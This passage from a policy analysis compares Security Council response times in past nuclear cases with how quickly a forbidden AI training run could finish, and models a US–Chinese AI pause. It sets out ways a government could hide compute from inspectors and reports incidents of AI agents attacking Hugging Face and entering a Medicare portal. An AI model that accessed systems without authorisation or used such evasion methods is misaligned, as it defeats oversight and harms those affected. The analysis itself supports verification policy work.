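where $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the kilograms of uranium that go in, come out as product and are left as waste, and each $x$ is the share of uranium-235. Dividing $S$ by the work that all the centrifuges do in a year gives the breakout time in years.

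The framework allowed Iran to enrich uranium with 5,060 centrifuges. Suppose each centrifuge does one unit of enrichment work a year, and Iran wants 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

| Starting material | Amount needed | Uranium-235 share in the waste | Work needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 5,500 kg | 0.3% | 4,820 units | 348 days |
| Uranium at 3.67% | 750 kg | 0.7% | 1,310 units | 95 days |
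| Uranium at 60% | 42 kg | 15% | 61 units | 4 days |

The second row shows why the deal limited stocks as well as machines. Iran had about 10,000 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, far more than the 750 kilograms in the example, and agreed to keep only 300 kilograms enriched to 3.67 per cent. Using that 300 kilograms first would still cut two to three months from the 348 days, so the official estimate presumably allowed for less productive machines or for time lost in rearranging them.

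Starting with uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the same plant would need days instead of almost a year. The 42 kilograms in the third row already contain a significant quantity of uranium-235, and before the June 2025 strikes Iran had more than ten times as much. The IAEA estimates that converting the product to metal would add one to three weeks. A state that wanted a cruder bomb could skip the last stage of enrichment, since the agency counts uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more as usable in weapons.

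### Was a year enough?

Heinonen and Henderson write in *How to Make Sure Iran's One-Year Nuclear Breakout Time Does Not Shrink* that Washington believed a one-year breakout time would be long enough to detect a breach and take diplomatic or military action. They warned that more efficient centrifuges would shorten it. US officials were confident in the one-year figure. One said, in a statement published by the United States Institute of Peace, that experts from the Department of Energy and its laboratories had evaluated the technical proposals.

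Critics disputed the calculation. Heinonen said the real breakout time would be "clearly below" a year (Daoud 2015, *Top Critics Warn Iran Nuclear Deal Will ‘Clearly’ Leave Less Than One Year*). FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) objected that the estimate assumed Iran would add no centrifuges for a year after expelling inspectors, even though it would have thousands in storage. The political scientist Alan Kuperman put the number of spare centrifuges at roughly 14,000 and called the longer breakout time "effectively worthless".

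The objection about spare machines was sound, but Kuperman's conclusion went too far. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* agreed that Iran would try to use the spares but said that installing and balancing thousands of centrifuges takes considerable time. Belfer Center's *Iran Op-Ed's Fatal Flaw* added that even the most sceptical analysts in the Israeli government, which opposed the deal, had not called the longer breakout time worthless.

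A more serious criticism was that a year might be too short even if the calculation was right. In *The Iran Time Bomb*, Hayden, Heinonen and Takeyh wrote that after the first sign of a violation, the US intelligence chief could take months to become confident enough to present a case to the president. Iran would dispute the evidence, and the United States would then have to persuade the other governments involved, including Russia and China. The three writers also expected Iran to cheat in small steps so that no single violation would provoke a crisis, according to the text republished by Derasat, a Bahraini think tank.

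Crisis Group, which works to prevent wars, thought six, 12 or 24 months made little practical difference. US forces were already in the Persian Gulf, so air strikes could begin within days of clear evidence, with or without international approval.

Both arguments can be right, because one is about an international consensus and the other is about a decision by a single government. The Council's record supports Hayden and colleagues. If confirming a violation had taken even two months, that would have used up the 43 days left over in Iran's case.

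The one-year figure also covered only declared plants. Cochran cites an estimate that a secret centrifuge plant able to make 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent each year would fit in about 500 square metres and probably use less than 100 kilowatts. A violation there might continue for months before anyone noticed.

### Would the actual responses have been in time?

The Council's fastest binding response to a nuclear referral, on Iraq, took 28 days. That is too slow if the state already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal or in unirradiated compounds. It would be just in time for irradiated fuel, which takes one to three months to convert. In Iran's first case the response took 177 days, which would be too slow for irradiated fuel as well. At that pace, the Council could act in time only if the state started with low-enriched uranium and needed about six months or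 longer to convert it.

These comparisons leave out the time between detection and referral, which was about four months or longer in every nuclear case except Iraq's. In four months, a fully prepared state could have converted any of the materials except low-enriched uranium.

Such a state is a worst case, and most violators are less prepared. But the Council can also act too late when it has much more time. North Korea tested its first bomb 1,335 days after its second referral and five days before the first broad sanctions. It had a reprocessing plant and the spent fuel removed from its reactor in 1994. Using the agency's estimate for irradiated fuel, it could have had the plutonium ready by about the end of March 2003, three months after it told the inspectors to leave. The Board referred the case on 12 February, so the Council would have had about 47 days to act before the plutonium was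 ready.

The response was late, but a faster one might not have worked. North Korea may already have had enough hidden plutonium for a bomb, since nobody had resolved the discrepancy that inspectors found in 1992. It also carried out five more tests after the sanctions began. The eight-year freeze under the 1994 deal delayed the programme more than any Council measure had by 2006.

Iran did not build a bomb during the 1,447 days that its first case took to produce a binding measure. The Council had time because Iran's programme was still small. Under the assumptions in the example, the 160 or so centrifuges that ElBaradei saw at Natanz in 2003 would have needed 30 years to make the material for one bomb from natural uranium.

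Lack of capacity is a weaker explanation for Iran's later restraint. According to Crisis Group, Iran's breakout time was below six months for about four years before the 2015 deal, and it did not try to build a weapon. Sanctions, fear of an attack and Iran's own view of its interests could each explain this. A state with a short breakout time will therefore not necessarily try to build a weapon, but the Council's speed does not enforce an agreement that relies on such restraint.

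In the second case, when the Board made its finding in June 2025, Iran could have enriched its 60 per cent stock to weapons grade within days or weeks. Israeli and US bombing interrupted enrichment during the 454 days before the referral, so Iran's failure to build a bomb since then does not show that the Board had time to wait. Inspectors still cannot verify how much of the stock survives, so nobody outside Iran can confidently calculate its current breakout time.

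## How quickly could a forbidden AI training run or deployment be completed?

The nuclear breakout calculation has a close equivalent for AI training, with chips in place of centrifuges. The unit of work is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. Analysts usually count chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of an H100, a chip made by Nvidia. The training time is

$$t = \frac{C}{N \times s \times u}$$

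where $C$ is the total FLOP the run needs, $N$ is the number of chips, $s$ is the FLOP each chip can do per second, and $u$ is the utilisation, or the share of that speed the run achieves in practice.

An H100 can do roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so the table is based on an assumed utilisation of 40 per cent. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would therefore do $4 \times 10^{18}$ useful FLOP per second and finish a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days.

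| Size of the run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 289 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 40 years | 4 years | 145 days |
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 79 years | 8 years | 289 days |

A well-run project could be faster than the table shows. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic when they estimate training costs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. 8-bit arithmetic is less precise than 16-bit but about twice as fast on an H100. Together, the two assumptions would cut every time in the table by 60 per cent. Breakdowns and failed attempts would lengthen these times.

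Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million and 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion, not including buildings and electricity. Many governments could afford 10,000.

### Where the proposals set their limits

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four of them would ban training runs above a specified size.

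Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, set the lowest limit on training runs, at $10^{24}$ FLOP. They would also require approval and monitoring for any run above $10^{22}$. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above $10^{25}$. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both set the limit at $10^{27}$ and would require a licence above $10^{25}$.

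A cluster of 10,000 H100s would therefore reach the lowest limit in 3 days and the highest in 8 years. But passing a limit does not necessarily give a violator a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they write, nobody knows what scale of training would produce one. They estimate that training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone can already download. The same 10,000 chips could do that much computing in 12 to 15 days.

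A low limit is still useful because it gives early warning. Suppose the dangerous capability takes $10^{27}$ FLOP and a violator has 100,000 H100s. The run would take 289 days but would pass $10^{24}$ FLOP after 7 hours. If the agreement only banned runs above $10^{27}$, inspectors would have no breach to report until the model was finished. Under the licensing rules in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, an unlicensed run would be in breach after 3 days. However, a low limit requires inspectors to watch far more computing, most of it harmless, and governments may find it hard to treat a small breach as an emergency.

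Some proposals also limit how fast a cluster may compute. Koopmanschap and Barten list a ban on clusters above $10^{19}$ FLOP per second for *A Narrow Path* and above $10^{20}$ for *Keep the Future Human*. If these limits refer to the chips' nominal speed, they allow about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. A cluster at the lower limit would need 8 years to reach $10^{27}$ FLOP, and one at the higher limit would need 289 days. To go faster, a violator would first have to assemble more chips than the limit allows, and inspectors might see that before any training began.

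Scher and colleagues go much further and would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP.

### Using a declared data centre

A government could break the agreement fastest by using a data centre that inspectors already know about. The chips would already be installed and powered, so the government could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did in 2002, and start training the same day. Other governments would know at once that something was wrong, though perhaps not what the chips were doing. A training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would finish 145 days later.

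After the main run, the model would need further training, known as post-training, to follow instructions or get better at particular tasks. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP for post-training, which 10,000 H100s would reach in 7 hours. In practice the work probably takes much longer, because developers test the model, change something and train it again. But a violator might settle for an unpolished model if it only wanted to use it internally.

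Experiments could add far more time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10 per cent of the computing that OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. If a violator needed the same proportion, its experiments and 145-day run would together take almost four years on the same cluster. It would probably need less time, since it could copy published methods or do its experiments lawfully at a small scale before breaking the agreement. It might also have a half-trained model from before the agreement took effect.

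A government could also cheat a little at a time while inspectors remain in the country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a check called compute accounting. A data centre records what its chips have done, inspectors verify parts of the record, and the operator must then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run.

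To rule out a forbidden training run at a large site, inspectors would have to account for almost all of the site's computing. On the assumptions in the table, a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours, while a site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99 per cent of the site's activity over a year to rule out one such run, and more than 99.9 per cent to rule out a run of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning a sample of the declared work at a data centre that both sides trust, but no such centre exists, and they expect most of the methods in their survey to need years of development.

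### Building a hidden one

A secret cluster takes longer to prepare. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies the AI industry, tracks the construction of the largest US data centres using satellite images and permits. Unless it has evidence of a delay, it assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, which allows time to fit out the interior and install and connect the chips. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take 29 days at a declared site with 10,000 H100s. If a hidden site with the same chips took 150 days to fit out, it would finish the run 179 days after its roof was completed. A violator could save some time by using an existing building.

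The extra months help other governments only if they notice the construction. Otherwise, the violator could start training with nobody looking for it.

A violator also needs chips that nobody has counted. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster.

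The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about AI, is more confident. Its *AI 2040* proposes that the United States and China agree to develop AI slowly and in the open. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about the proposal, report its claim that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing capacity is in large data centres that governments could declare. However, 1 per cent of 20.2 million chips is still about 200,000, twice as many as the 145-day run would need, although their owners are presumably scattered.

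The project also argues that a covert effort using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. This seems right as long as the open efforts keep advancing. But if an agreement stopped all their progress, the covert effort would only have to pass the level they had already reached.

### What inspectors could find

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders could find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody was trying to hide them. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts of electricity, almost all of which turns into heat. The building may cover only about 2,000 square metres, but it needs large cooling equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. Satellites can photograph this equipment without the host country's permission.

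The evidence for this threshold is thin and comes mainly from one computer program, written by Joshua Clymer, that searches satellite images for data centres. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

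A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. With 100, the equipment fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, which investigators could check one by one. But millions of ordinary commercial customers each use about as much power as a 100-chip site.

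A government trying to hide a site would do better than these figures suggest, for example by putting the chips underground or inside a factory that already used a lot of power. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore do not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be hard to conceal.

The danger from an undetected site depends heavily on where in that range it falls. With 10,000 H100s, a violator could reach $10^{25}$ FLOP within a month but would need four years to reach $5 \times 10^{26}$, and a defector or a leaked invoice might well expose the site in that time. With 100,000 H100s, reaching $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP would take less than five months. Smaller sites are easy to hide but can do little alone. A site with 1,000 H100s would need 289 days to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP.

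However, small sites could work together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each, which could do the work of one site with 100,000. Each would be too small for satellites to find reliably. Developers have already trained large models across several sites, and researchers are reducing the amount of data that the sites must exchange.

Scher and Thiergart think a government would accept a 30 per cent increase in cost to evade an agreement in this way. If the increase came from extra computing, the 145-day run would take 188 days. Twenty sites might not be easier to keep secret than one, since each needs staff, power and a fast connection to the others, and a single informant could expose them all.

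### Better algorithms make the run smaller

The table of training times will become out of date even if no chip gets faster, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. If the computing required falls by a factor of $a$ each year, a model that takes $C_0$ today will take

$$C(y) = \frac{C_0}{a^{\,y}}$$

after $y$ years. Estimates of $a$ vary widely. The next table applies several that Cunningham and colleagues collected to a model that takes $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP today, or about four years on 10,000 H100s.

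| What the estimate covers | Yearly factor | Run needed after two years | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run, small models | 1.5 | $2.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP | 643 days |
| Main training run, largest models | 2.5 | $8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 231 days |
| Main training run, another estimate | 3 | $5.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 161 days |
| All stages of training | 3.5 | $4.1 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 118 days |
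| All stages, highest estimate | 10 | $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 14 days |

After two years, the same 10,000 chips would need between two weeks and 21 months to train the model. At a factor of 3, near the middle of the estimates, a site that might escape detection could train it in about five months, which now takes a cluster ten times as large.

Progress might be slower under an agreement, because these estimates come from years when companies could test new methods on ever larger models. The first two rows come from a study that found faster gains at large scale, so a ban on large runs could push the rate towards the lower figure. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they do not think a limit on computing can contain it alone.

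People disagree about how much algorithmic progress depends on large-scale computing. In online comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040*, one commenter predicted that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. Neither gave data, but if the first commenter is right, counting chips in large data centres will eventually miss the violations that matter most.

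The agency could lower its limit each year to keep up. But each reduction would shrink the smallest site that could break the rules, until inspectors could no longer find it. Koopmanschap and Barten call this an enforcement breaking point. They think inspectors could still track new chips and watch declared sites after the search for hidden sites had become hopeless.

### How fast could AI improve after the first run?

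If a forbidden training run produces a model that can do AI research, the violator could use it to develop a better model, and then repeat the process. Forecasters disagree strongly about how fast this would go.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to advance quickly. In its example, which Gan adopts for his model of a US–Chinese pause, it takes 18 months to go from an AI that can automate the engineering side of AI research to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's model, the first half of the improvement takes about 15 months and the second half about three, because more capable systems speed up research and the supply of chips keeps growing. If inspectors found such a project after 15 months, it would be only halfway through the improvement but about three months from completing it.

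Gan treats the 18 months as a judgement and also tests a slower case of 36 months. Gan reports that the median forecasts for this stretch in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) range from 9 to 18 months. But the forecasters also leave a 10 per cent chance that it takes much longer, ranging from more than 3.6 years in one forecast to more than 15.5 years in another.

The AI Futures Project bases its expectations partly on how quickly AI systems have learned to complete long tasks. METR, a US organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Early in 2026, two of the project's forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time for this length from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5, because new models had kept up the fast trend seen since 2024.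 If the length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year.

This trend is good evidence that AI is getting better at software work, but weaker evidence about how quickly AI could improve itself, which also depends on experiments, chips and new ideas. The project's forecasts have also changed a lot. In December 2025, its new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, and a few months later the forecasters shifted their estimates to earlier dates.

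Cunningham and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating by itself if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. In their model this requires

$$r \times e \times k > 1$$

Here $r$ is how much algorithms improve when research effort increases, $e$ is how much a more capable AI adds to that effort, and $k$ is how much capability rises when algorithms improve. Each is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If their product is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one, but if it is below 1, progress slows unless someone adds more people or chips.

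They measure capability with an index published by Epoch AI. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9 per cent since companies introduced coding agents, AI systems that write software largely on their own. The feedback is therefore about 60 per cent as strong as it would need to be for acceleration to sustain itself.

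Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has likewise found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues do cite a self-reported productivity gain of roughly fourfold from the company's documentation for one of its models. But people tend to misjudge their own productivity, and researchers who write code four times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run their experiments.

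The slower view also rests on uncertain data. Cunningham and colleagues call their figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation, note that the 9 per cent has been rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly speeds up. A government that waited for visible acceleration before taking a violation seriously could therefore respond too late.

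The question Cunningham and colleagues ask matters especially for a hidden project, which cannot easily get more chips without attracting attention. If the feedback is too weak to sustain itself, the project will slow down as improvements become harder to find, and other governments may have years to discover it. If the feedback is strong enough, the project could speed up without more chips.

The chips that accumulate during a pause shorten the catch-up time in Gan's model, and they would also speed up this later stage. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer that resumes work with those chips will pass later milestones faster than it would have without the pause.

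### Deployment can take hours

A government or company that already has a forbidden model can break a ban on deploying it without another training run. How long this takes depends on the kind of deployment. A developer can use a model internally as soon as training ends. It can also offer the model to the public as an online service, which it can later switch off, or publish the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download.

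Published model weights cannot be recalled. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. Once strangers in several countries have copies, an order to delete the original has almost no effect. The time to respond to publication therefore runs out within hours, and any useful action has to come before the files go online.

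Chip controls could still limit the damage. A very large model needs expensive hardware, so someone who downloads it may not be able to run it, and a government that controls the large data centres can limit how many copies run at once. Chip controls work less well for small models. Scher and Thiergart note that some can run on a laptop, and that inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model to monitor its use. They suggest keeping the weights of dangerous models in a few closely guarded data centres, but expect that protecting them against the most capable governments could take many years.

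An incident in July 2026 gives an idea of how quickly a deployed system can do harm and how long others may take to find out. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, five days after it began, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

In the other incident, an AI agent gained access on 18 June to a portal of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The US government received notice 84 days later, on 10 September.

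These were company incidents rather than treaty violations, so they are weak evidence of how fast inspectors would work. No agency had a mandate to monitor the systems, and no state was accused of a violation. OpenAI could also search its own records to identify the agents that attacked Hugging Face. An international agency would need a government's cooperation to see such records, and a government that had deliberately deployed a forbidden system would have a strong reason to withhold them.

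## Would past response times have been fast enough for AI?

Subtracting the Council's past response times from the training times in the previous section gives a rough answer. The table shows the results, assuming that inspectors detect the violation and the agency refers it to the Council on the first day of training. A positive number is how many days of training would remain when the Council acted, and a negative number is how many days after the end of training it would act.

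| Violation | Time to complete | Iraq, 28 days | Iran, binding order, 177 days | Iran, sanctions, 322 days | North Korea, second referral, 1,340 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{25}$ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 3 days | −25 | −174 | −319 | −1,337 |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 29 days | 1 | −148 | −293 | −1,311 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 100,000 H100s | 145 days | 117 | −32 | −177 | −1,195 |
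| The same run at a new site, from the finished roof | 295 days | 267 | 118 | −27 | −1,045 |
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP on 10,000 H100s | 1,447 days | 1,419 | 1,270 | 1,125 | 107 |

Detection and referral on the first day is a generous assumption. In North Korea's second case, the agency referred the matter to the Council 119 days after the public accusation. If the accusation came on the first day of the 145-day run and referral took that long again, the Council would act two days after the model was finished, even if it moved as fast as it did on Iraq.

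The first two rows are less alarming than they look. A run of $10^{25}$ FLOP is only about twice the size of the one that trained the freely available gpt-oss-120B, so a violator could break a low limit in three days and still not have a dangerous model. Other governments mostly need to know how long a violator would take to overtake them.

### Gan's model of a pause

Gan's working paper, dated November 2026, tries to answer that question for two rivals that have agreed to stop improving their AI. The leader is six months ahead. The follower secretly resumes work, while the leader stays paused until it discovers the breach and responds.

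The follower advances through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows, which Gan calls diffusion. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, it catches up after

$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

where $G$ is the gap in capability, $a$ is the amount that the follower's own research closes each month, and $\delta$ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month. In the full model, where research also speeds up, $\delta$ is 10.6 per cent and copying provides 81 per cent of the follower's progress at first. The last part of the gap is slow, because by then the follower has little left to copy. It therefore needs 12 months to make up a six-month lead.

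Gan took those 12 months as an input from the AI Futures Project, which had proposed the figure based on judgement, and chose the rates of research and copying to match it.

In Gan's model, a follower that cheats later in the pause catches up faster. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. Quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats in month 12 has the same gap to close as one that cheats on the first day, but twice the research capacity, so it catches up in 8.61 months instead of 12. The catch-up time falls to 7.10 months if the cheating starts in month 18, and to 5.74 months if it starts in month 24.

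Gan gives the example of a follower that starts cheating in month 12 and is detected ten months later. Inspectors would have met the one-year detection standard that was adequate on the first day of the pause, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they detected the cheating.

### Where the 6.89 months come from

The model covers catching up and also includes a game in which each government decides whether to join the agreement and whether to cheat. Gan gives each country a payoff, in arbitrary units, of 2.5 if both comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other country does not respond in time.

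Inspectors discover a breach at random, at an average rate of $m$ findings a month. If the leader has $w$ months in which a finding would still be useful, the chance of a finding in that time is $1-e^{-mw}$. A country that is caught in time falls back to the payoff for racing. It will comply if cheating pays no more on average than complying:

$$3.2\,e^{-mw} + 1.0\,(1-e^{-mw}) \le 2.5$$

This works out as $mw \ge \ln(2.2/1.5) \approx 0.383$. The less time there is, the more intensive the monitoring has to be.

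But monitoring costs each country $27m$, and neither will pay more than it gains from the agreement, which is 2.5 minus 1.0. So $m$ can be at most $1.5/27$, or about one finding every 18 months. Putting the two limits together gives

$$w \ge \frac{0.383}{0.0556} \approx 6.89 \text{ months}$$

The time available is the catch-up time minus the delay in responding. If it is less than 6.89 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would cost more than the agreement is worth, and the two governments would no longer choose to cooperate. With an immediate response, this would be the case from month 18.9 of the pause onward.

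### The Council's record in Gan's example

Subtracting 6.89 months from the catch-up time gives the longest response delay that the agreement could tolerate.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 5.1 months, or 155 days |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 3.4 months, or 102 days |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.7 months, or 52 days |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.2 months, or 6 days |
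| 24 | 5.74 months | None |

In Gan's model, the leader responds by resuming its own AI development, which its government can order alone. Gan tests delays of up to two months but does not compare them with the Security Council's record. The comparison below replaces the government's order with a Council decision.

The Council's 28-day response to Iraq would have been fast enough until about month 15 of the pause. Its 40-day response to North Korea in 1993 would have been fast enough until month 13 or 14, although Resolution 825 was only an appeal. On the first day of the pause, the limit would have been 155 days. The Council took 177 days in one Iranian case, which is 22 days over that limit, and 322 days in another, which is more than twice the limit. It took almost nine times the limit to respond to North Korea's second referral.

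The figures for Iran also make the Security Council look faster than it was, because they start from the IAEA Board's referral. In Gan's game, the delay starts with a public finding. Counting from the Board's finding, the binding order took 310 days and the sanctions took 455.

A resolution would not by itself stop a training run. The leader in Gan's model recovers its position through its own actions, but a Council order works only if the violator obeys or other states can force it to. In month 12, a resolution passed after 28 days would leave 24 of the 52 days to get the data centre switched off. Iraq was still blocking inspectors about three weeks after Resolution 707.

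The Council has one advantage over the response in the model, because an order to stop the violator does not depend on anyone's willingness to race. In the model, the leader responds by resuming development, which is dangerous if racing is dangerous. When Gan replaces the game's mild risks with those of the scenario behind it, in which a race leads to catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after about six months, when safety research has made a race less deadly, and the agreement holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

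That advantage disappears if the violator is the United States or China, since either could veto the order.

### Changing the assumptions

The tolerable delay varies greatly with the inputs. The next table gives it in days, using the same subtraction for several of Gan's other cases.

| Assumption | Start of the pause | Month 12 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 155 | 52 | None |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 260 | 157 | 70 |
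| Monitoring costs twice as much | None | None | None |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 200 | 96 | 9 |
| Follower has as much computing power as the leader | None | None | None |
| The same, and monitoring costs half as much | 30 | None | None |
| Rivals equal in every way, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 155 | 4 | None |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring cost half as much, the Security Council's 177-day response to Iran would have been fast enough at the start, and its responses to Iraq (28 days) and North Korea (40 days) would still have been fast enough after two years. Verified safety research also helps, because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Both countries then have less to gain from cheating and more reason to pay for inspectors.

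The result is much worse if the follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research. At the start of the pause it is six months behind, but it would catch up in 4.4 months. That is less than 6.89 months, so the agreement could not begin even if the Council responded instantly. If monitoring were half the price, the agreement could begin, but the Council would have about 30 days to act, just long enough for a response as fast as the one in Iraq's case.

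Cooperation can survive longer delays if computing power grows more slowly. If the follower's research capacity grows half as fast, its initial catch-up time rises to 13.3 months and the tolerable delay rises to 195 days, 18 days longer than the Council took to issue its first binding order to Iran. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, cooperation ends at month 10.9 even with no delay.

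An agreement that stopped the growth altogether would keep the catch-up time from shrinking. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could do this by halting chip production, because so few companies are involved. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three firms make the memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. It is unclear whether governments would accept the cost.

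The overall pace of AI progress has little effect on the result. In Gan's slower case, where AI takes 36 months instead of 18 to surpass human scientists, the agreement ends at month 19.1 instead of 18.9. But Gan assumes a 12-month catch-up time in both cases, and people who disagree about how fast AI will advance may well disagree about that too.

### How far to trust the numbers

Gan, an economist, wrote the paper alone. He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the code, and he says he checked all the output. The steps that lead to 6.89 months are simple enough to check by hand. The inputs are the weak point, because Gan has no evidence for how much governments value survival or control, and he chose the monitoring cost of 27 for illustration. He calls the dates conditional boundaries and warns against reading them as estimates of how long a treaty would last.

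The figure of 6 days at month 18 is especially sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. Lowering the monitoring cost from 27 to 26 would raise it to 14 days. The finding that the time available shrinks is more dependable. As long as chips accumulate and the capability gap stays the same, a response that was fast enough early in the pause will eventually be too slow.

The model is too lenient in one respect, because it tests only whether a country would gain from cheating on average. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of getting away with it. A government that fears a single successful breach would want better odds. The leader would need a window of about 12.5 months to keep that chance at 50 per cent, even with the most monitoring the two countries will pay for. That is longer than the catch-up time on the first day.

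The model may be too strict in treating being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In Gan's own simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months is overtaken, but it restarts on schedule and is still the first to surpass human scientists, in month 39.6. It recovers because its research is much faster than that of the follower, which no longer has anyone to copy. Missing the deadline is a disaster only if the follower can do something decisive with a temporary lead, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

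### The case that months would be enough

The most optimistic estimate comes from the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the proposal, reports that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips. The project calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 per cent of its chips, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. Even a response as slow as the 1,340 days in North Korea's second case would leave more than six years of a ten-year breakout time.

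The ten-year forecast is for a very advanced capability, and a dangerous model could come much sooner. A site with 1.5 per cent of the advanced chips that Epoch AI attributes to China would have about 17,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, they could complete a training run of $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in about 860 days. A response as slow as the sanctions on Iran would still come in time if somebody found the site within the first 538 days.

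Large violations are also easier to notice. Scher and Thiergart put the power use of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. If satellites spotted a new site of that size when the roof was finished, the Council could take 177 days to act and still have 118 days left before the 145-day run ended. But a determined government could avoid drawing on the public grid. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce enough electricity for a site like this.

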